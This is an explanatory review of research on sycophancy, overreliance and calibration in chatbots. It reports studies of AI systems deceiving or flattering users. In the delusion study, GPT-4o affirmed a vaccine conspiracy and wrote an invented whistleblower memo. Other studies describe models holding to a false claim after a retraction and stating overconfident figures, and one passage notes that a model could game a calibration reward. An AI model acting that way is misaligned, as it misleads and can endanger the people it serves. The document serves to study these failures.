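*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven small, openly available models on questions that each had a fixed wrong answer. A simulated user promoted the wrong answer with growing insistence over several turns, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. In one example, the model at first correctly said that toads are frogs. It switched to the wrong answer after the user insisted they are not, and gave the wrong answer again when the user asked it to disregard the earlier messages and rely on facts.

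Shnaidman measured what remained of the false claim by subtraction:

remaining effect = chance of the wrong answer after the reset − chance of the same wrong answer in a fresh conversation

The remaining effect is the rate of wrong answers after a reset minus the rate in a fresh conversation, so a model that is wrong 60% of the time after a reset and 10% of the time in a fresh conversation has an effect of 0.50. Mistral-7B had an effect of 0.659 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions on many subjects, and 0.247 on TruthfulQA. Two larger Qwen models almost fully recovered on TruthfulQA but had effects of 0.262 and 0.272 on MMLU-Pro. These results would fit the idea that a model is easier to mislead where it knows less, as in Huang and Zhang's study of moral questions.

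Different ways of repairing the conversation had very different success rates across the 14 combinations of model and question set:

| Repair | Combinations that returned to normal |
|---|---|
| User's retraction, a system instruction or the model checking itself | 2 or 3 of 14 |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Rebuilding the question from its facts | 12 of 14 |
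| Removing the conversation that contained the claim | 14 of 14 |

Removing the conversation was almost certain to work perfectly, because it gives the model nearly the same input as a fresh start. The failure of the retractions is more informative, but the standard for recovery was strict, so some of the combinations that failed may have been close to normal.

Adding trustworthy evidence while leaving the false claim in place also raised accuracy, from 36.8% to 92.9%. But the benchmark supplied this evidence, and a naive user has no such source to paste in.

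The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may recover better. Few users argue for a wrong answer as persistently as the simulated user did. But the simulated user also admitted the mistake, which real users can do only after discovering it. Someone who wrongly believes their tablets are antibiotics may mention this once and then ask ten more questions, which the model answers as if it were true.

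#### Memory

Starting a new conversation is sensible after a chat has gone wrong, but it helps less if the chatbot carries over information from earlier ones. Many chatbots now keep a memory profile, a stored summary of information about the user. Researchers at MIT tested five models and found that such profiles tended to make the models agree with the user more.

A profile can also prevent errors. It might list a medication that a patient forgets to mention, which would help with the missing details in the Oxford transcripts. But it might also record that the patient distrusts doctors or left school at 15, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned that memory could make the effect they saw with artificial biographies occur in everyday use. Users who rely most on a chatbot give it the most material for a profile, so both the benefit and the risk are likely to be greatest for them.

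#### Conversations about delusions

Agreement is most dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. In 2025, journalists reported cases in which long conversations with chatbots appeared to have encouraged delusions, and some ended in hospital admission or suicide. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, examined whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in such conversations, and whether tests through the programming interface (API) that software developers use match what people see in the ChatGPT chat window.

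The study tested two versions of ChatGPT, each reached in two ways, using 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, symptoms of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. This made 56 conversations, and in each one another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied every message by hand for the conversations in the chat window. Two research assistants graded each of the 1,120 replies for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

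In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o told the user "You're not imagining a conspiracy", helped develop a theory about relabelled vials, and offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo. It then wrote the memo, said it read like a real internal leak, and asked whether the user wanted to include it in a file for their mother. The invented evidence could easily have convinced her too.

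GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation continued. GPT-5's pattern is safer for someone whose delusion is getting worse. But GPT-5 was still far from safe overall, with nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and more sycophancy than disagreement. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital while continuing to type, and GPT-5 responded as though this were true.

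Testing only through the programming interface would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour there as in the chat window, and suggested outside help only one fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the programming interface than in the chat window.

The sample was small, with 14 conversations in each setting, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). Twenty turns is also short compared with the hours some users spend in a single session, and the researchers switched off memory between conversations. The large differences between the two versions are probably real, because they held whichever grader's scores the researchers used. But the study tested ChatGPT with a simulated person, so it does not show how many real users become deluded or get better.

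### Not knowing which model is answering

People can learn from experience when a chatbot is reliable, but only if it stays the same, and chatbots often change. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the programming interface in October 2025 and compared the results with those from that August for the same service and the same 14 opening messages. The August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by their co-author Samuel Paech. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the service had the same name. The service could also have become more harmful without a change of name.

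The model can also change within a conversation. OpenAI uses software called a router to send some sensitive messages to a reasoning model, so a person may get answers from two models in the same chat. Even specialists may be unable to identify the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not establish which one Ramaswamy's team had tested in ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI had revealed only that its health products used models from the GPT-5 family. A user who reads that a particular model gives good medical advice may have no way to tell whether that model is answering.

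## Why non-experts accept false answers

To reject a false answer, a person has to suspect that it may be wrong, know how to check it, and find checking worth the effort. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that the deadline for appealing against a parking fine is two weeks later than it is. A solicitor who handles such appeals may remember the right date, but the driver has to doubt the date, realise that the notice or the council's website gives it, and take the time to look.

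An error gets through if any one of these steps fails. Suppose a user suspects 30% of the false answers they receive, knows how to check half of those, and bothers to check half of the ones they could. They catch 7.5% of the false answers and accept the other 92.5%. Doubling their suspicion to 60% would still leave them accepting 85%. (The figures are invented, and they assume that a proper check always finds the error.)

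### Suspecting that an answer is wrong

People who can't check advice tend to judge it by how it sounds. This often works with human advisers, because it takes some knowledge of tax to write a fluent, detailed and well-organised explanation of a tax rule. A language model writes in that style whether or not it has the facts right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as expert mimicry, and gives citations, structured answers and a confident tone as examples.

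In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay readers notice when an AI-generated medical answer is poor. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four doctors judged whether each answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They picked 30 of each, along with 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten of these 90 answers without knowing who had written them.

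| Lay readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

None of the differences in this table between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant, but readers found the low-accuracy AI answers significantly easier to understand. Length does not explain the ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

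In one of the published examples, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said it would not, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That answer sounds cautious, and a patient would have little reason to suspect that it points to the wrong operation.

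The results overstate how readily people accept false answers, because the "low accuracy" group included any answer that most of the four doctors rated "maybe" or worse, not only false ones. The readers were also imagining themselves as patients, and some of the doctors' replies were terse or badly typed, which may have lowered those replies' ratings. GPT-3 is now very old, but a better model's remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

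#### How much the explanation adds

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, rated their confidence in each answer, and then received advice on five of the questions. In one experiment, with 420 students, the last question was always one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI supported the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with GPT-4.5, while others saw only a single sentence stating the AI's answer. The conversation persuaded 42% of students to switch to the wrong answer, and the single sentence persuaded 17%.

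GPT-4.5 was told to persuade and was allowed to make false statements, so an ordinary chatbot would probably change fewer minds. But the students already knew the answer, an advantage that most people who ask a chatbot for help don't have.

People were somewhat harder to talk out of a correct answer when they were more confident in it. Combining results from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% sure of, and 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. People who were 50% confident were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one, while those who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to be moved towards a true one. Naive users are likely to be among the less confident.

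Knowing that you don't know something is a reason to be careful, but an AI's answer can weaken that awareness. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to AI advice said "I don't know" less often and instead gave answers that were more often wrong. They were also roughly two and a half times as confident. The advice was usually wrong, so the loss of accuracy is not typical of everyday use. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it happened despite the poor advice.

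Experience with chatbots may help people notice when something has gone wrong. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) compared conversations by how skilfully people used the AI. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible to the user. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of conversations, but only 22.1% of those were invisible. Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations and 14% of the most skilled users', a much smaller gap than in the share of failures that were invisible. The two groups were different people making different requests, so the comparison does not show that training a novice would have the same effect.

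### Knowing how to check

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, watched what people did when a model gave them false information. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them three tasks to do with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each task had a 15-minute limit and required a different kind of check:

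- Ranking 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, which participants could check against common sense. The researchers had the model give a wrong ranking and defend it.
- Summarising a 700-word scientific article, which participants could check against the article. The model's summary contained 11 planted errors.
- Planning a trip to Copenhagen, which participants could check with a web search. The model gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices.

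For the summary and trip tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final work. For the survival task, it was how much further the participant's final ranking was from the experts' ranking with the model than without it.

The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and used software to group similar stretches of behaviour. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 held up on data kept aside for testing, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. They described five patterns:

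| Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task carefully before using the model |
| Survival | Went back to the model for each item | Read the model's answer once, then ranked the items alone |
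| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small edits at precise points in the text |
| Survival | Hesitated, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

In the last pattern, nine people became suspicious but checked the answer by asking the chatbot that had given it. Participants could also use a search engine. One person in this group asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which was a good objection because the model had said matches were crucial there. A participant who had argued with the model reported that "it convinced me". The model had instructions to stand by its errors, and an ordinary chatbot might have backed down.

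People with lower overreliance still used the model. One asked it about conditions on the moon and how each item might be useful, then ranked the items without its help. This leaves fewer decisions to the model, though it would not have protected someone from false facts about the moon.

The study shows which behaviours are associated with overreliance, but not whether changing them would reduce it. The time limit encouraged copying, and each pattern appeared in only one or two tasks. Liu and colleagues inferred what people were thinking partly from brief reports written afterwards, and acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who will overrely.

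Asking a second chatbot is a better check than asking the same one again, but it fails if both make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with two AI advisers. Overall, when players started with the right answer, the AIs misled them 1.7% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the figure rose to more than 10%.

### Deciding whether to check

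Even someone who knows how to check an answer may reasonably decide not to. A rough rule gives the most that a check is worth:

value of a check = chance of error × chance that the check finds it × cost of accepting the error

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a mistake would cost £200, and a check finds half of the errors. Checking an answer then saves £5 on average. If the check takes 20 minutes and the user values their time at £12 an hour, it costs £4, so it is just worth doing. A novice who finds only 20% of errors saves £2 on average, which is less than the check costs. In practice the user has to guess every figure except perhaps the time, and a fluent answer encourages them to guess a low chance of error.

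People do seem to weigh effort in this way. Those interviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked an AI's work less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes seemed low, or when they trusted the AI. One recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check its work. The leading models now rarely invent citations, so their users probably get fewer such reminders, even though subtler errors remain.

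Survey results differ widely on how often people check chatbot answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never and only 14 said always. Those figures imply a sample of about 1,000, so about 1.4% said they always checked. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% said they always verified factual content. The second survey asked about particular kinds of output, which may explain part of the gap, but self-reports are clearly a poor guide to how much people check. Neither figure shows whether the checks found any errors.

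In the experiments on saying "I don't know", people who were paid to be accurate asked the AI for advice less often, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance somewhat more often. But they still admitted it far less often than people who had no AI available, so lack of effort was only part of the problem.

### Advisers backed by an organisation

Users may scrutinise a bank's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant less than a general chatbot, because they reasonably assume that the organisation stands behind its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews existing evidence on how people respond when such advisers are wrong. Direct studies of these advisers in real use are rare, so most of the evidence comes from related settings such as AI-assisted search and simulated advice.

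The review separates three things that researchers often treat as the same. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification is comparing the answer with another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. A person can be sceptical without checking, or check without finding the error. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Even those studies often tried to change scepticism or verification without measuring it directly.

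Several things made people rely less on wrong answers, including visible inconsistencies and cited sources. In tests across three subjects, descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail also helped people find its errors. General warnings had weaker and more mixed effects. These results suggest that people need to know which part of an answer to doubt.

Few studies have measured both scepticism and checking, so it is still largely unknown whether scepticism leads people to check. One result suggests that scepticism may do little by itself. An intervention that criticised AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated. Similarly, a customer could believe that chatbots make mistakes and still accept what their bank's chatbot says about an overdraft fee. Blanchard and colleagues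 also found no study that compared different kinds of content, so it is unclear whether people check a medical dose more carefully than a hotel's opening hours.

### Why rarer errors can be easier to accept

When errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so users have less reason to check. In the example above, halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% cuts the value of the check from £5 to £2.50, which is less than it costs. The errors that remain may then meet less resistance. Suppose a developer halves a chatbot's errors and users become more trusting as a result:

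| Invented figures, per 1,000 answers | False answers | Share accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| After | 25 | 90% | 22.5 |

The number of errors falls by half, from 50 to 25, but the number accepted falls by only a quarter. The improvement still helps these users, and would even if they accepted all 25 remaining errors. More careful people, however, can end up accepting more errors than before. Someone whose acceptance rate rose from 40% to 90% would go from accepting 20 errors to accepting 22.5.

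Researchers who study automation have seen complacency in both experts and novices. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes evidence that people miss more failures when they monitor highly reliable systems. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar idea with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 résumés. According to Big Think, recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly, and performed worse than recruiters with a poorer AI. If that summary is accurate, complacency outweighed the benefit of the better AI. However, the recruiters were paid to judge job applicants, which is quite different from asking about one's own health.

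Jones and colleagues provide more direct evidence on conversations with language models. In their first experiment, students learned after each of the first four conversations whether the AI's advice had been right. They then faced a question they were unsure about, and the AI argued for the false answer with some of them. It persuaded 96% of these students if its earlier advice had always been correct, and 71% if half of it had been wrong. The groups were small, with only 24 and 21 students.

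In the experiment with 420 students, the AI's record made a clear difference only when students were told whether its earlier advice had been right. Those who were told accepted the final false answer 67% of the time from an AI that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. For those who were not told, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust also tended to start high and fall when people learned of errors, so a good record mainly preserved the trust they already had.

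These findings suggest that complacency depends on users being able to tell that a chatbot is accurate. Someone who uses one to fix code soon learns whether the advice worked, and may become less careful as the model improves. But someone who asks about pensions may not find out for 20 years. That person's trust may change little as the model becomes more accurate, but if it is already high, they will still accept most errors.

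The experiments also compared extreme records, such as four correct answers out of four and two out of four. A person who asks 20 questions would get one error on average at an error rate of 5% and half an error at 2.5%, a difference too small to notice from experience. If a real improvement of that size makes people more trusting, it will probably do so through advertising, news reports or the opinions of friends.

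### Children, older people and people in distress

These experiments provide little direct evidence about vulnerable users. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues were 22 on average. Jones and colleagues tested students with an average age of about 21 in three experiments and adults with an average age of 37 in the fourth. Most of the lay readers Shekar and colleagues recruited were between 18 and 49. None of the three studies tested children, older people or people in mental distress as separate groups.

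Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested models with sad messages, and Kirgis and colleagues tested them with simulated delusions. Both groups measured the models' responses, not whether a real person in distress would believe them.

There is a little evidence on individual differences. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but only by about 4 percentage points for a typical difference between people. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Whether those people also accept more false answers is unknown.

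The three steps may fail differently for each vulnerable group, and some groups may not accept more errors than other users do. An older person may know less about chatbots than a student but much more about pensions. A child may lack the knowledge to suspect an answer but have a parent who can check it. Severe distress could make checking feel impossible, even for someone who knows how. Each of these possibilities would need its own experiment.

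### Experts who accept errors, and users who reject correct answers

Expertise does not reliably protect people from accepting errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark, and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the more than 1,300 teachers in the experiment were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI. They had the skill to judge the work, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

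Experts can also notice an error and leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of those ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But their doubts made little difference to their own ratings. When they could revise these, they changed 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

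The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting a correct answer. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* underrelied more often than they overrelied, missing 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from an AI's correct answer. When one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the figure rose to 64.5%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes research in which people often underestimated how reliable an imperfect automated system was, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect.

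General suspicion can do more harm than good when an AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of their overrides were mistaken. They would have made better decisions by accepting all the advice, even though they had some ability to spot errors and rejected 39% of the wrong advice compared with 28% of the correct advice.

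Changing the interface did not improve that ability. With one of the versions tested, participants accepted correct advice more often than with another (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). They made more correct decisions with that version only because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same change would have led to more mistakes.

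## Stated confidence, and how non-experts read it

A chatbot could help people who can't tell which answers are false by stating how likely each answer is to be right. A driver who reads that a parking appeal is due within 28 days, but that this answer has only a 60% chance of being right, has a reason to check the notice. This protects the driver only if the figure is accurate and the driver understands it and acts on it.

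### Measuring calibration

A single answer can't show whether a confidence of 70% was accurate, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group many answers by stated confidence and measure what percentage of each group is right.

| Stated confidence (invented figures) | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 | 0.5 |
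| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 700 | 525 | 75% | 15 | 10.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 13 percentage points, the sum of the last column. This model is overconfident in every group, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures don't help users judge any particular answer. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% on the other 400, of which 160 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But a user of model B can check the 40% answers first, which include 240 of its 300 mistakes, while a user of model A can't use the confidence figures to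 choose which answers to check.

AUROC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and model B scores about 0.79.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Model A scores 0.21 and model B scores 0.15.

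### Where to find a model's uncertainty

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, which software can record. These probabilities are most useful for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, that answer was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at the same probability were right 55% of the time.

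Longer answers are harder to assess by their probability because the same fact can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them, so a low probability for one may reflect its wording rather than doubt about the city. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reasoning model usually settles on an answer while it writes out its reasoning, so the final answer gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

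Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the meanings of the answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a measure of disagreement called semantic entropy in 2023:

semantic entropy = −(sum over meanings of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers with a given meaning. If seven out of ten answers say Paris, two say Rome and one says Lyon, the entropy is about 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. Measuring entropy would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Adam Kalai's birthday, which were different each time. But it takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it misses any error that the model repeats. If a chatbot gives the same outdated tax threshold ten times, the entropy is zero. Kelly and colleagues found that many errors repeat like this.

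Researchers can also train a probe, like the one Wen and colleagues tried, to predict from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whether an answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A probe could in principle detect a repeated error, if the activations differ from those behind a true answer. But a falsehood that the training text presented as fact may look the same as a truth. Probes can also perform poorly. A simple probe that Damani and colleagues trained had an ECE of 10 points but an AUROC of only 0.55, so its average confidence was about right but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

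Ordinary users can judge a model's confidence only by what it writes, such as "I'm 90% sure". The model generates this figure the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure can be unstable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence varied even when it gave the same answer several times.

A mistake that the model learned as fact is the hardest to catch. The model is likely to assign it a high token probability, repeat it each time the question is asked, and state high confidence in it. Only a check against an outside source, such as a current official web page, is likely to expose it.

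### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration. OpenAI compared the base model with the finished one on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The base model's probabilities for the four options closely matched how often each was correct, but the finished model's did not. The comparison covered all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from reinforcement learning. It also used token probabilities, which people chatting with GPT-4 never saw.

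Training on text tends to leave base models well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this calibration can extend to the meaning of an answer. They repeatedly sampled answers from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. Base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, while post-trained models and models that reasoned step by step were not.

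One explanation is that training can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. When a model reasons first, its answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Post-training with reinforcement learning has a different goal from training to predict text, so the theory gives no reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after it.

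Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage in six openly available models, again with MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE in points, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 |
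| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 15.8 points, and 13.1 points of that increase remained when the researchers removed the chat format and prompted the finished model like a base model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the worse calibration to developers' habit of optimising accuracy without measuring calibration.

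The chat format affects stated confidence partly because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a possible answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models' confidence in the same answer was 18 points higher when it appeared in their own turn. When the models chose from labels between "very low" and "very high" instead of giving a percentage, the difference was 27 points.

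A user might therefore get a more realistic estimate by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct. They would have to avoid sounding attached to the answer, since models tend to agree with a user's stated opinion. Even if the estimate were lower, they would not know from it what was wrong.

#### The position in 2026

The best commercial models now estimate their own reliability fairly well on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

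Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. This model's stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. The test was small and had only one human participant, and a model can also improve its Brier score by getting more answers right.

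Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models 102 tasks that involved reading charts and tables from images:

| Model | Answers right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had shared first place in ConfidenceBench, but here it was overconfident by 13.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, though an average can't show whether it was less confident on the few questions it got wrong. In a separate test, models had to find answers among many irrelevant financial documents, and the best models were right between 68% and 81% of the time. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were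 right or wrong. Sánchez works for an AI company, and the document test had only 41 questions, so a larger independent test would be useful.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the judgements of newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google match their stated confidence better than those of their predecessors. This is some evidence of progress, but the test measures consistency, and a consistent model can still be overconfident.

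### Training models to state honest confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, and scored each pair with this formula:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right:

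| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest figure, 60%, earns the most. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. A model that states its confidence honestly receives p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward still favors giving the best answer.

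This matters because a model could otherwise cheat by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Under this formula, that answer scores zero, less than the average score of any honest attempt with some chance of success. Some other penalties would favor the deliberate mistake. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would still score zero.

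Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Other questions: right | ECE | AUROC |
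|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the results of a model that always claimed to be 100% sure. The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, without changing the reward, reduced its ECE only from 37 points to 34.

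Users' questions rarely resemble a training set, so the 21-point error on unfamiliar questions is a better guide to what users would experience. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model could also assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

#### Why confidence stays bunched at the top

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason these rewards achieve less than they should. Before calibration training, the three models they tested gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and often gave high confidence to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 20% has almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right.

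After training with the reward that Damani and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still mostly stated high confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Someone asking a hard question would therefore see nearly as high a confidence figure as someone asking an easier one.

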